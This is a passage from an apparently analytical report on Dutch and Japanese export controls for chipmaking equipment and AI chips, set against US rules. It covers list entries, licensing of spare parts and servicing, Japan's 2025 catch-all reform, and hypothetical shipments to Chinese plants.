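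Klever's reason was again that the scanners could help make chips for advanced military applications. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said that technological advances had increased the risks, "especially in the current geopolitical context". She expected nine licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. As before, the requirement applied to every destination outside the EU.

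In October 2024 Klever published a second list, the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (Staatscourant, 2024). From 1 December it covered other chip technology, quantum technology and 3D printing. An accompanying general licence reduced the paperwork for exports to certain destinations.

The largest extension of the chip equipment list took effect on 1 April 2025 and kept the same geographical scope. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) added inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers, and certain tools that measure the alignment of layers to within half a nanometre. It also added cleaning tools, several kinds of deposition tool, and software for optimising the patterns on deep ultraviolet masks.

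Another new entry covers equipment that raises the output of a listed scanner by at least 1 per cent. If a scanner processes 200 wafers an hour, a module that lets it process 202 needs a licence. Without this entry, a Chinese plant could have bought more capacity for its existing scanners even if the Dutch government refused to license new ones.

Klever justified the additions with the same military argument. The Dutch government (2025) quoted her as wanting to "maintain control over who gains possession of what technology".

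The national list became shorter in November 2025 because the EU's 500-series had taken over many of its entries. The Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) repealed the second list and removed the overlapping items from the chip equipment list from 15 November. These changes tidied the law and did not reflect a change in security policy. Customs converted existing licences automatically.

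| Equipment | First on a Dutch list | List after 15 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners with an alignment error of up to 1.50 nanometres | September 2023 | EU |
| Scanners with an error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres | September 2024 | Dutch |
| Pellicles, crystal-growth tools and the two original kinds of deposition tool | September 2023 | EU |
| Cleaning tools and further deposition tools | April 2025 | Dutch |
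| Inspection and measuring tools | April 2025 | Dutch |
| Equipment that raises scanner output | April 2025 | Dutch |
| Software for optimising mask patterns | April 2025 | Dutch |

The 1970i and 1980i therefore remain under national control only. If a chipmaker in Germany sold a used 1980i to China, the Dutch licence requirement would not apply, but German officials could require a licence under Article 10 on the basis of the Dutch entry.

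The EU list update of 20 November 2026 partly overlaps with the remaining Dutch entries, including on the deposition of molybdenum and ruthenium, so the Dutch list may shrink again.

### Spare parts, software and servicing

The Dutch list covers much of what a scanner needs after its sale, because its lithography entries include specially designed parts, software specially designed for using the machines, and the technology necessary for using them. In EU export control law, "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair.

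Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send a Chinese plant specially designed replacement parts or new control software for a 1980i scanner, even if it sold the scanner in 2020. Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions* reported at the time that the requirement applied to machines already sold. A standard pump that also fits other equipment would still need no licence.

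The exemption for basic repair information applies to equipment that is uncontrolled or licensed. It may not cover the 1980i, which is now controlled but which ASML never needed a Dutch licence to export.

Most of these rules don't seem to cover inspection and measuring tools. The entry for these tools doesn't mention specially designed parts, and none of the list's software or technology entries refers to the tools. As the list is worded, a Dutch company would need a licence to export a new inspection tool but apparently not to send spare parts for it.

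The rules on engineers' work are less clear. The Dutch government's *Export control policy for strategic goods* classifies repair and maintenance of dual-use goods as "strategic services". Since April 2025 the chip equipment regulation has been based partly on the Strategic Services Act, a change Klever described as a legal clarification. But the regulation's central prohibition covers exports of equipment, parts, software and technology, and does not mention labour.

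NOS asked the ministry for a yes or no on whether any company would need a licence to service equipment on the list. Officials referred the journalists to an earlier answer, in which they had written that "export for maintenance" of controlled equipment had needed a licence since 2023. That phrase clearly covers parts and software. It is less clear whether it covers an engineer who flies to Shanghai with no controlled parts or software and uses only general skills. Such visits are probably of limited use for an advanced scanner, because most serious repairs would require some of the manufacturer's technology.

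### Why the government chose a list

The ad hoc requirement suited the policy poorly because it can be imposed only where there is a link to a forbidden end use. Schreinemacher's argument concerned what advanced chips can do in general and did not depend on evidence that a particular plant supplies the Chinese army. Article 9 allows a national list based on that kind of argument.

This explains why the government needed a different power, but not why it defined the control by type of machine, since Article 9 apparently also allows a rule limited to certain destinations or kinds of plant.

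When Klever added the older scanners, she gave predictability as a reason, saying the Dutch chip industry "needs to know what it can expect". With a list, an engineer at ASML can compare a machine's alignment error with a published number. An ad hoc order can arrive after the company has negotiated a sale, and a rule for advanced plants would require the company to find out what each customer makes. The government also says it chose the list's entries "surgically" to avoid disrupting supply chains, and it consulted the companies concerned on the later amendments.

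The list has been only moderately predictable, however. The government amended it three times in just over two years. Companies had two months' notice of the first version and eleven weeks' of the April 2025 additions, but only one day's notice of the requirement for the 1970i and 1980i. Klever wrote that the short notice was meant to spare the industry significant disadvantages. A longer delay would also have given Chinese buyers more time to stockpile machines.

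A list also suits a government that describes its export control policy as country-neutral. The regulation treats exports to China and the United States alike, and officials consider the destination only when they decide each application. The neutrality is therefore mostly formal, but it probably makes the policy easier to defend against Chinese complaints of discrimination. It also means that exporters need licences for harmless sales to allies.

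Legal certainty also matters for enforcement. In 2024 the government proposed an explicit ban on breaching the conditions of an export licence, because prosecutors found it hard to rely on an implied rule. Legal certainty is also a reason to prefer a published list to a broad rule about advanced plants. If a company exports a listed scanner without a licence, prosecutors can prove the scanner's technical characteristics. Under a rule based on what the customer makes, they might also have to prove what the company knew about the customer.

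Listing the 1970i and 1980i also helped return licensing decisions from Washington to The Hague, because section 734.4(a)(3) of the US regulations relaxes American jurisdiction over such scanners if the exporting country has listed them. An ad hoc order would not have had this effect. Klever did not mention the effect in her announcement or the explanatory note, so any influence on her decision can only be inferred. It is a plausible reason for the September 2024 amendment, but it cannot explain the original list, because the United States introduced the provision only later in 2023.

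No single reason accounts for every version of the list. The limits of the catch-all best explain why the government used Article 9, while predictability and enforcement explain why it used technical entries. The American rule gave it another incentive to list the older scanners.

### What case-by-case licensing allows

The government has stressed with each extension that the list is not an export ban. Officials decide each application based on the goods, the stated end use, the end user and the destination. They can attach conditions to a licence and can later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. They had evidently withdrawn at least one by February 2024, when the minister answered parliamentary questions about an article on the withdrawal of an ASML export licence.

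Dutch policy differs from American policy mainly in its treatment of Chinese-owned advanced plants, for which US officials start from a presumption of denial. Suppose such a plant makes 28-nanometre chips on one line and 7-nanometre chips on another, and a listed scanner on the older line breaks down. US officials would probably refuse to license a replacement part. Dutch officials could license the part on condition that the plant uses the scanner only for older chips, while refusing equipment that would raise the scanner's output. They could also approve one repair and refuse the next if they learned that the plant had moved the scanner to the advanced line.

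This flexibility depends on officials being able to check what happens in the plant. The 2013 guide gives the example of fire retardants that can also be used to make poison gas. For sensitive destinations, the government may ask for stronger guarantees, which range from a simple end-user declaration to inspections of the customer's factory. Inspections of an advanced Chinese chip plant would be much harder to arrange, and inspectors might not be able to tell which chips a scanner had processed the week before. Dutch customs finds only one or two breaches of export licence conditions a year across all strategic goods. That could mean that exporters comply well, or that customs misses many breaches.

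Companies can also submit a trial application before they finish negotiating a contract. If the answer is negative, a company may abandon the sale without ever making a formal application that officials could refuse.

The published figures give little idea of how strict the Dutch are about exports to advanced chip plants. Officials refused about 1.5 per cent of the dual-use applications they decided in 2024, but that figure covers all goods and destinations. In June 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, called the checks on exports of sensitive technology "extremely robust", according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). Outsiders cannot test this claim without figures on refusals for China. Sjoerdsma has since said the MATCH Act goes much too far, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*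 (2026).

Dutch officials could match the American presumption of denial for listed machines without changing the law, by refusing every licence application for an advanced Chinese-owned plant. They could also relax that policy without announcing it. This discretion is useful to the Dutch government, but it makes the controls harder for Washington to verify.

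## Japan: the catch-all reform of October 2025

Unlike Article 4 of the EU regulation, Japanese law lets the government require a licence for unlisted goods that may help to make conventional weapons in China. Until 9 October 2025, exporters needed that licence only if METI, the trade ministry, had told them to apply. Since then, exporters of some unlisted goods have had to apply even if METI has not told them to, provided their own records point to a weapons connection.

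### How Japanese law sorts goods and destinations

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. One cabinet order under the act covers goods, another covers technology, and ministerial orders add the technical details. According to METI, the order on goods has a table of 16 categories. The first 15, starting with weapons, make up the control list. Category 16 is the catch-all, which covers almost everything else except food and timber.

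Category 16 supports two controls. The older one concerns weapons of mass destruction and applies to any unlisted item. Exporters have to apply for a licence if METI notifies them, if their documents show that the goods will help develop, produce or use such weapons, or if the buyer is involved in that work and the goods are not clearly meant for a harmless use. The second control, for conventional weapons, dates from 2008 and was much weaker.

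METI divides destinations into three groups. Group A consists of 27 countries with strict export controls of their own, including the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. The second group consists of countries under a UN arms embargo. The rest are "general countries", and the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune notes that these include China. Taiwan, which is not in Group A, is also a general country.

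METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), a set of slides on the reform, shows how the conventional-weapons control changed for each group:

| Destination | Before 9 October 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | No catch-all | Informed trigger for all unlisted goods |
| Countries under a UN arms embargo | Informed trigger and end-use test for all unlisted goods | The same, plus an end-user test |
| General countries, including China | Informed trigger for all unlisted goods | The same, plus end-use and end-user tests for specified items |

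The two tests are Japan's version of the knowledge trigger. For exports to China, they apply only to "specified items", a short list of goods that METI considers risky.

### Why METI changed the rules

METI's *中間報告* (2024), an interim report by the ministry's advisory subcommittee on export controls, lists fairness between Japanese companies as one reason for the reform. METI advises exporters who ask about a planned sale, but it can then notify them that the sale needs a licence. A careful company that asked about a Chinese customer could therefore lose the order to a competitor that had not asked and received no notice. A knowledge trigger applies to both companies, whether or not METI has notified them.

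The subcommittee also thought Japan had fallen behind its allies, which expected exporters to act on what they knew about military end use in more countries than Japan did. For the United States, it looked at the rule on military end use and end users, which covers 49 kinds of item for China. So Japan was catching up with that rule rather than with the American control on advanced chip plants.

Japan also made the reform because Russia was obtaining Western goods through third countries. These included members of Group A, and Japan's catch-all controls did not apply at all to exports there.

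These points rested on a broader argument that a state with its own industry can take technology with no foreseeable military use today, develop it at home and later put it in a weapon. Older technology matters too, since ordinary electronic parts can end up in drones. This reasoning is quite close to the American case for cutting off whole plants. But the subcommittee considered strict control of all dual-use technology unrealistic and wanted METI to concentrate on the riskiest transactions.

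It also recommended lighter paperwork for some chipmaking parts. METI had already allowed bulk licences, which cover repeated exports, for certain listed pumps and valves used in chip production. The subcommittee wanted to add pressure gauges and parts for a type of filter, including for exports to countries outside the international control groups, because it saw little risk of diversion. By then, American suppliers had for eighteen months needed a licence to supply any pump to an advanced Chinese plant.

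### Which unlisted goods carry the new duty

METI defines the specified items by customs code, regardless of technical performance. The six groups are machine tools; radar and radio equipment for navigation or remote control; integrated circuits; drones, spacecraft and their parts; navigation instruments; and inspection instruments. The controls also cover technology for designing, making or using these goods.

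The integrated circuits include processors, memory, amplifiers and a code for everything else, so any finished chip not on the control list is a specified item, however old its design. The inspection group consists of oscilloscopes, recording multimeters, some other recording instruments and certain optical analysers.

METI did not include chipmaking machines, which have their own heading, 8486, in the international customs system. The first group does include machines that remove material with ion beams or plasma arcs, which could describe etching, but machines that etch chips fall under 8486. A commenter in METI's public consultation also understood that chipmaking and inspection equipment were outside the reform as goods.

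*Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company TIMEWELL, says the inspection group includes equipment for testing and inspecting chips. That is probably too broad. A chip plant may well use oscilloscopes, but machines built to inspect wafers have separate customs codes, which are not on METI's list either.

The omission of chipmaking tools is a little odd given the subcommittee's advice to METI. It recommended choosing goods that raise serious security concerns and whose end use the exporter can realistically check, such as equipment that the exporter installs and maintains on site. Chipmaking tools meet the second condition very well because the manufacturer's engineers keep visiting the plant, whereas loose chips are hard to check because the seller may never see them again. But METI was reacting to evidence from the war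 in Ukraine about Japanese machine tools and electronic components, which probably explains its choice. The most advanced chipmaking tools were also already on the control list.

A specified item loses that status when it leaves Japan inside a product with a different customs code, as METI (2025) confirms in its answers to exporters' questions. An unlisted etching tool therefore stays outside the new tests even though it contains dozens of controller chips. If the manufacturer later ships one of those chips separately as a spare part, the chip is a specified item. The American foreign direct product rule treats components almost the opposite way, because a single chip can bring a whole listed machine under US jurisdiction.

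### What an exporter has to know

Under the end-use test, an exporter of a specified item needs a licence if the contract or another document it has obtained shows that the goods will be used to develop, produce or use conventional weapons. It also needs one if the importer, the end user or their agents tell it that the goods will be used this way.

The end-user test is met if the contract, certain documents or a message from the buyer's side shows that the end user develops, produces or uses conventional weapons, or has done so in the past. The exporter then needs a licence unless the goods are clearly for something else.

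Both tests depend on what is in the exporter's files. In a separate set of answers, METI (2025) considers an exporter who has learned from press reports that a customer makes weapons. Knowing this is not enough to meet the end-user test. What the exporter could have found out normally does not matter either, since only documents it actually obtained in the ordinary course of business count. METI encourages companies to consult commercial databases but does not require them to.

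The American "reason to believe" standard is far stricter than METI's, and even BAFA's reading of the EU rule covers easily available sources that an exporter knows of but has not consulted. METI's approach gives companies the certainty the subcommittee wanted, but it also gives them a reason not to collect documents that might raise concerns.

It does not give complete protection. METI considers an export illegal if a salesperson had a revealing document before shipment, even if the compliance department finds it only afterwards. The export was legal if the information first reached the company after shipment.

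### From order to licence decision

Suppose a Japanese manufacturer receives an order for ten ordinary oscilloscopes from a large Chinese company. The order comes from the company's telecoms division.

The manufacturer first compares the oscilloscopes with the control list and finds that they fall below its thresholds. It then looks up their customs code, which makes them specified items. If the order had been for vacuum pumps, the manufacturer could have ended its conventional-weapons check here, unless METI had sent it a notice, but it would still have had to complete the separate check for weapons of mass destruction.

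The manufacturer then checks the end use. The contract states that the oscilloscopes will test mobile phone base stations, so the first test is not met. If the buyer had written in an email that they were for testing missile electronics, the manufacturer would have to apply at once.

The end user is more of a problem, because a brochure in the sales department's files shows that another division of the same company builds armoured vehicles. METI looks at the legal entity as a whole, so the company counts as a weapons producer even though its telecoms division has nothing to do with vehicles. The company would not meet the test if a separate subsidiary or its parent company built them. This makes the Japanese test much more lenient than the suspended American affiliates rule.

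The manufacturer now has to decide whether the civil use is evident. METI's 20-point guideline for this draws on the American red flags. The buyer should explain where it will install the goods and what equipment it will connect to them, ask for the usual warranty, and not order an abnormal number of spare parts. The guideline also adapts the American example of a small bakery placing a suspicious order, in this case for several high-performance lasers.

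If the telecoms division gives the address of its laboratory and its answers are consistent, the manufacturer can ship without a licence. If it refuses to say where the oscilloscopes will go, METI presumes that their location is unclear, and the manufacturer must apply for one.

The application includes the contract and the evidence that triggered it, and officials can ask for more. They might approve the sale once the buyer identifies the laboratory, or refuse it if the vehicle division shares the equipment. METI's slides on the reform don't include a presumption of denial for China.

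The reform distinguishes between countries by naming some friendly ones that get easier procedures. Holders of a special bulk licence can supply specified items to the armed forces of India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam without applying each time.

### Diversion through trusted countries

Before the reform, METI could not use either catch-all to stop an unlisted item going to a Group A country, even if it had good evidence that the buyer would send the item on to Russia. It can now notify the exporter that the sale needs a licence. According to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025), the main purpose is to stop items from being routed through Group A countries to evade controls on exports to other countries.

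For example, METI might learn that a German distributor has been reselling Japanese controller chips to a Russian drone factory. It could notify the Japanese supplier, which would need a licence for the next shipment to Germany. Without such a notice, the supplier has no duty under the catch-alls to check sales to Group A countries.

The power covers all unlisted goods, so it could also apply to a chipmaking tool on its way to China through South Korea. METI would still need to see a risk that the tool will be used for weapons. The subcommittee described these notices as a last resort and expected METI to work first with the authorities in the country concerned, which has its own export controls.

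### The End User List

METI has published a list of foreign organisations of concern since 2002. At first it covered only possible involvement in weapons of mass destruction and missiles. METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) announced that the version in force from 9 October 2025 would also cover conventional weapons. That version lists 835 entities from 15 countries and regions, 87 more entities than the previous one. Hamamoto gave the same total in November 2026.

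An exporter whose customer is on METI's list has to apply for a licence unless the goods are evidently for a harmless use. METI states that the list is not an embargo, and the exporter makes the initial judgement about use. For weapons of mass destruction, the exporter checks whether the goods could be used for the type of weapon that METI associates with the customer. An exporter might not need a licence to sell goods relevant only to missiles to a customer listed for chemical weapons, if nothing else about the order is suspicious.

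The conventional-weapons entries are stricter in that the exporter has to consider all the information it could obtain, not just what is in its files, and must apply for a licence if any doubt remains. But for China these entries matter only for specified items. If METI listed a Chinese chipmaker solely for conventional weapons, a Japanese company could still sell it an unlisted deposition tool without a licence, unless METI sent a notice.

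By contrast, suppliers to companies on the US Entity List need a licence even when they can show that an order is harmless. METI has described how the United States added major Chinese chip companies to that list: the memory maker JHICC in 2018, Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022.

METI's announcement of the October 2025 version of its list names no entities, so it does not show whether any Chinese chipmaker was added. Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list* reports that additions in December 2023 included China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. China then accounted for 101 of the 706 entities on the list, far fewer than Iran's 223. Even if SMIC were on the list, the consequences would be much milder than those of a US listing.

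Japan can ban exports to named Chinese companies. Its sanctions over the war in Ukraine prohibit exports to 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus, 31 of which are Chinese.

### The chip equipment list

For chipmaking tools, Japan has relied mainly on list control. In May 2023 METI added 23 kinds of advanced equipment to the control list, with effect from 23 July. Hamamoto groups them by production step:

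| Production step | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools for cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium; atomic layer deposition |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; coating and developing machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for three-dimensional structures and for very deep, narrow holes |
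| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Tools that remove voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Mask inspection for extreme ultraviolet lithography |

Exporters need a licence for every destination, but they can use bulk licences with simpler procedures for 42 countries and regions. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Japan and Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Sales to about 160 other destinations, including China, need individual licences.

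METI has kept extending its list controls on chip technology. In May 2025 it added, among other items, mask-writing tools and machines for nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the wafer's coating instead of projecting it with light. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025) announced controls on modules and assemblies containing field-programmable logic devices, chips that users can reconfigure after purchase. These controls have been in force since 14 February 2026. The chips themselves were already on the list, but building one into a larger product could exempt it from the controls. The new entry closes that gap for field-programmable logic devices, but the catch-all for conventional weapons leaves a similar gap open for all other types of chip.

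The list does not name China, though the American controls of October 2022 prompted it. The government said it made the 2023 additions to complement Wassenaar while taking account of other countries' controls. A list openly aimed at one country would have fit poorly with that explanation, because Wassenaar has a rule against targeting particular states. Hamamoto argues that leaving China unnamed also bases the controls on the risk of military diversion rather than on a country's identity.

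Trade law and Chinese retaliation may also have contributed to the neutral wording. The subcommittee later insisted that any new kind of trade control comply with World Trade Organization rules. China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in July 2023, shortly before the Japanese controls took effect. The wording evidently did not prevent friction, but it let Japan treat China differently through licensing without saying so in the regulation.

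The catch-all would have been a poor substitute for a list control in 2023. METI could have sent notices about sales to China, but it would have had to write to each supplier and identify a risk of use in weapons, neither of which a list control required.

### Whether the catch-all can reach a commercial chip plant

Under the informed trigger, METI can send a notice about any unlisted item, from a complete etching tool to a pump. The difficulty is that there must be a risk that the goods will be used to develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, or weapons in category 1 of the control list.

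METI interprets "military" narrowly. A military vehicle is one whose design and specifications suit it only for armed forces, so an ordinary lorry that an army buys for transport does not count unless the army fits it with a gun mount. An ordinary processor presumably does not become a military item just because an army uses it in an office computer, but building it into a missile would count as producing a weapon.

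A tool that makes the processor is another step away. In its answers to exporters, METI distinguishes between two kinds of supply:

- **Parts for production machines.** If a company exports a part for building a general-purpose machine, and the machine will later make weapons, the part is not directly used for weapons and the control does not apply.
- **Parts for weapon components.** If the exported part will be used to make a component that goes into a weapon, METI considers it directly used for weapons.

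Under the first answer, most sales of unlisted parts to Chinese toolmakers fall outside the conventional-weapons control. For example, the control doesn't cover a motor for a general-purpose etching machine, even if one of those machines will go to a missile factory.

The second answer could let METI require a licence for an unlisted tool if a plant uses it to make chips specifically for weapons. The answer concerns parts, not production tools, but the same reasoning would plausibly cover an etching tool that makes guidance chips for a missile, because the chips are components of a weapon. Under Article 4, an EU government could not require a licence to export that tool to China unless the missile could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

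Neither answer connects a plant that makes phone chips for civilian customers to military use. A single legal entity that makes both phone chips and specially designed military chips is a harder case. It might meet the end-user test, but only for specified items such as oscilloscopes. To stop the export of an unlisted deposition tool, METI would have to send a notice and explain why the tool risks contributing to the production of the military chips.

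The subcommittee noted that a buyer's activities can change, so technology sold for civil use may end up in weapons years later. It considered that the existing catch-all for technology already allowed METI to take this into account. The catch-all for goods has the same wording. If it is read the same way, METI might be able to argue that equipment for an advanced plant creates a future military risk, even if the plant has no military customer today.

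The subcommittee chose to apply the idea only to technology. Companies that plan certain transfers, such as moving production to a foreign subsidiary or licensing it to a foreign firm, must report them to METI before signing a contract. Officials then discuss the risks with the company and can require a licence if they are still concerned. METI added technology for gallium nitride substrates to this scheme in August 2026.

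According to METI's slides, the measure does not cover goods. The subcommittee reasoned that the government can tighten controls on goods later, once a military use comes to light, whereas technology keeps spreading after a single transfer. That argument is fair for spare parts and consumables, which a chip plant has to keep buying, but less convincing for a lithography or etching machine, which may have run for years before anyone discovers what its chips are for.

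## Could these rules stop a shipment to an advanced Chinese chip plant?

Catch-all controls usually could not stop a shipment of goods that are on no control list. The Dutch and Japanese governments can use them against a chip plant only if they have evidence connecting it to weapons. For the Dutch, these must be weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

Three hypothetical shipments show how the rules differ. The first is a deposition tool and the second is a set of spare parts, both going to the same Chinese-owned plant, which makes 7-nanometre logic chips, mainly for phones, and has no known weapons customer. The third is a batch of AI chips going to a data centre in China. In each case, the supplier could be American, Dutch or Japanese. The Dutch and Japanese goods are assumed to be either outside US jurisdiction or exempt from US licensing.

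### An unlisted deposition tool

The tool deposits a fairly ordinary insulating film and meets no entry on the EU, Dutch or Japanese lists.

An American supplier needs a licence if it knows what the plant makes, because section 744.23 covers any item used in chip production there. BIS would normally start from a presumption of denial, unless a Dutch or Japanese tool does the same job and needs no American licence.

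A Dutch supplier can ship the tool. The supplier knows of no connection to WMD, so it has nothing to report, and the part of Article 4 on military end use doesn't apply to China. Without evidence of a WMD connection, the foreign ministry can't send an ad hoc order either. If officials heard about the sale in time, the minister could add this type of tool to the national list, as happened with ASML's older scanners at one day's notice. But the new entry would apply to all Dutch exports of such tools, including those to the United States.

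A German supplier could also ship, unless Berlin blocked the individual sale under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act.

A Japanese supplier can ship as well. METI's document-based tests for conventional weapons cover only specified items, which don't include chipmaking machines, and nothing in the company's files mentions WMD. METI could send a notice only if it saw a risk that the tool would contribute to weapons.

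If the plant also made guidance chips for a conventional missile, METI could plausibly require a licence, but the Dutch ministry still could not.

### Parts and repairs for an immersion scanner

ASML sold the plant a 1980i scanner in 2020. A specially designed sensor and a standard water pump have failed, and the plant wants an engineer to install the replacements.

The US and Dutch governments used to share licensing decisions on ASML's immersion machines. The Dutch government took over licensing for the whole line in September 2024, as van Gerven reported in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (2024). ASML therefore needs a Dutch licence for the sensor, whatever the plant's customers do, but not for the pump. Officials decide on licences case by case.

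Companies do sell unlisted scanner parts. The five Chinese customers in the NOS investigation of ASML's 2024 deliveries included a Beijing subsidiary of the chipmaker SMIC.

The engineer's visit is harder to stop. The shared EU rule on technical assistance doesn't cover the 1980i, which is only on the Dutch list. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a notice of national measures, lists seven member states that have extended the rule to machines outside the common list: Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary, the Netherlands, Sweden and, for Flanders only, Belgium. The Dutch version bans technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them, even if the ministry hasn't sent a letter. That ban doesn't cover a repair in a phone-chip plant, though the engineer would probably need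 a licence to pass on controlled technology.

American law covers much more of the job. An American company would need a licence to supply the pump, and the limits on US persons could prevent an American engineer from fitting it.

If the scanner were Japanese, the supplier would first check whether each part matched an entry on Japan's control list. It could ship an unlisted pump unless METI sent a notice. A controller chip shipped separately is a specified item, so the supplier would also have to check its files for a weapons connection, and it would find none for this plant.

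### An AI chip for a data centre

The chip can run AI models but falls below the thresholds for advanced chips. The data centre is commercial, and the supplier suspects that some of the data centre's customers work for the Chinese army.

Whether the American supplier needs a licence depends on the data centre. Section 744.23 requires one for a range of chips, including some ordinary processors with only low-level entries on the US list, if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. US rules define a supercomputer by its computing power and physical size, so a large data centre may qualify. The table of contents reproduced by CustomsMobile also lists sections on microprocessors for military users, on other military end uses and on military intelligence. A supplier with reason to believe that one of these applies can't ship without first checking whether it needs a licence.

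A Dutch supplier with the same suspicion can ship, because the Netherlands hasn't adopted the suspicion test. Even if it had, a suspicion of ordinary military use in China would not count. The ministry could intervene if it had evidence that a customer was using the data centre for nuclear weapons work. It could also use Article 10 if another member state had put the chip on its national list.

Japan's rules are stricter than Europe's in this case. A finished chip is a specified item, so the supplier must apply for a licence if its documents show that customers will use the chips to develop weapons, or that the data centre's operator makes weapons itself. Suspicion alone is not enough, and chips already built into a server would probably fall outside both tests.

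| Shipment | Supplier | Rule | Knowledge needed | Who must act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition tool | American | Section 744.23 | Reason to believe that the plant makes advanced chips | Exporter | Refusal, unless a foreign equivalent leads to case-by-case review |
| | Dutch | Article 4, WMD only | Evidence of a possible WMD use, or the exporter's positive knowledge | Ministry, or exporter by reporting | Ships |
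| | Japanese | Catch-alls for unlisted goods | Risk of use for weapons | METI by notice; exporter if its files reveal a WMD use | Ships |
| Scanner parts and repair | American | Section 744.23 for parts; section 744.6 for Americans' work | Reason to believe that the plant makes advanced chips | Exporter or engineer | Probably refusal |
| | Dutch | National list; WMD-only rule for labour | Whether a part or technology meets a list entry | Exporter | Sensor decided case by case; pump ships; visit probably goes ahead |
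| | Japanese | Control list; catch-alls for other parts | Whether a part meets a list entry, or a risk of use for weapons | Exporter for listed parts; METI for most others | Listed parts decided case by case; pump ships |
| AI chip | American | Supercomputer and military end-use rules | Reason to believe that the data centre or its customers qualify | Exporter | Licence needed if they do; otherwise ships |
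| | Dutch | Article 4, WMD only | Evidence of WMD work | Ministry, or exporter by reporting | Ships |
| | Japanese | End-use and end-user tests | Weapons work mentioned in the exporter's files | Exporter | Ships unless the files mention it |

### Arguments for reading the catch-alls more broadly

A determined ministry could try to interpret its existing powers more broadly. The most sweeping argument would be the one BIS uses for its own controls, that advanced chips contribute to weapons. If advanced chips strengthen armed forces in general, a machine that makes them is arguably intended, at least in part, for weapons.

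These rules are hard to apply to a chipmaking tool because several steps separate it from a weapon. The tool deposits a film that becomes part of a chip, another company puts the chip on a circuit board, and yet another builds the board into a missile. EU law extends to production equipment for items on a military list, but an ordinary processor isn't on one. METI likewise asks whether the use for weapons is direct.

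A more basic objection is that an argument about what advanced chips can do in general doesn't establish the expected use of a particular tool in a particular plant. Catch-alls depend on expected use, as Richter (2025) notes in *Vertrauen ist gut, Kontrolle ist besser*, a legal study of dual-use controls. The general argument instead supports a control list, and Dutch ministers have used it to argue for one.

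The Dutch government has rejected a similarly broad use of a catch-all before. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked whether it would require licences for all cyber-surveillance technology under the new EU catch-all. In its written answers, the *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2021), the government said this would go too far and interfere disproportionately with legitimate work such as cybersecurity. It added that the regulation offered no basis for such a measure, because it covers only items that are or may be intended for repression or serious abuses. The same reasoning seems to rule out an Article 4 order against every tool for every advanced plant.

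China's policy of merging civil and military industry also gives some reason to apply the WMD catch-all to a chip plant. If the army can call on any company's output, the plant's current customers are a poor guide to its future ones. But the same reasoning applies to every factory in China, so using it consistently would turn the catch-all into something close to a general embargo on the country. EU law doesn't contain such an embargo even for military end use.

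The Dutch ministry accepts much of the underlying concern, and told NOS that the intelligence services regard China as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. But it did not think unlisted parts needed a licence even when the customer was a military radar institute, so it is unlikely to think they need one when the customer makes phone chips.

The supercomputer argument has a stronger legal basis. Nuclear powers use supercomputers to simulate warheads without test explosions, and the EU's and Japan's WMD catch-alls both apply to China. If an AI chip were going into a computer at China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, European or Japanese authorities could make a strong case for requiring a licence. They would still have a fairly good case if the chip were going to a commercial data centre that rented capacity to the laboratory.

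The case for stopping a shipment gets weaker further back in the supply chain. Suppose the plant makes processors, a computer company builds them into a supercomputer, and the laboratory runs its simulations on that machine. A deposition tool for the plant is then several steps away from a warhead. The words "in connection with" in Article 4 might cover this if the plant were filling an order for the laboratory, but they would be much harder to apply if the laboratory had bought the same processors as everyone else.

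Officials can use the informed trigger on the basis of their own intelligence, whatever the exporter knows, but they still need evidence of a forbidden end use. Reliable intelligence that a plant makes excellent phone chips would not be such evidence.

Any order that stretches the rules would also have to be proportionate. Richter describes the freedom to export as the guiding principle of EU export law, supported by the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights. An order covering one machine is therefore easier to defend than one covering everything a company sells to a plant, especially if weapons work is a small part of the plant's business. The company could argue that a condition on how the goods are used would be enough. Officials could answer that nobody can check such a condition inside a Chinese plant. That is often a good answer, but they would need to support it.

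### What courts have decided

No published ruling appears to settle whether a government may use a catch-all control to stop supplies to a commercial chip plant. The closest cases concern other kinds of export decisions, so they offer only limited guidance.

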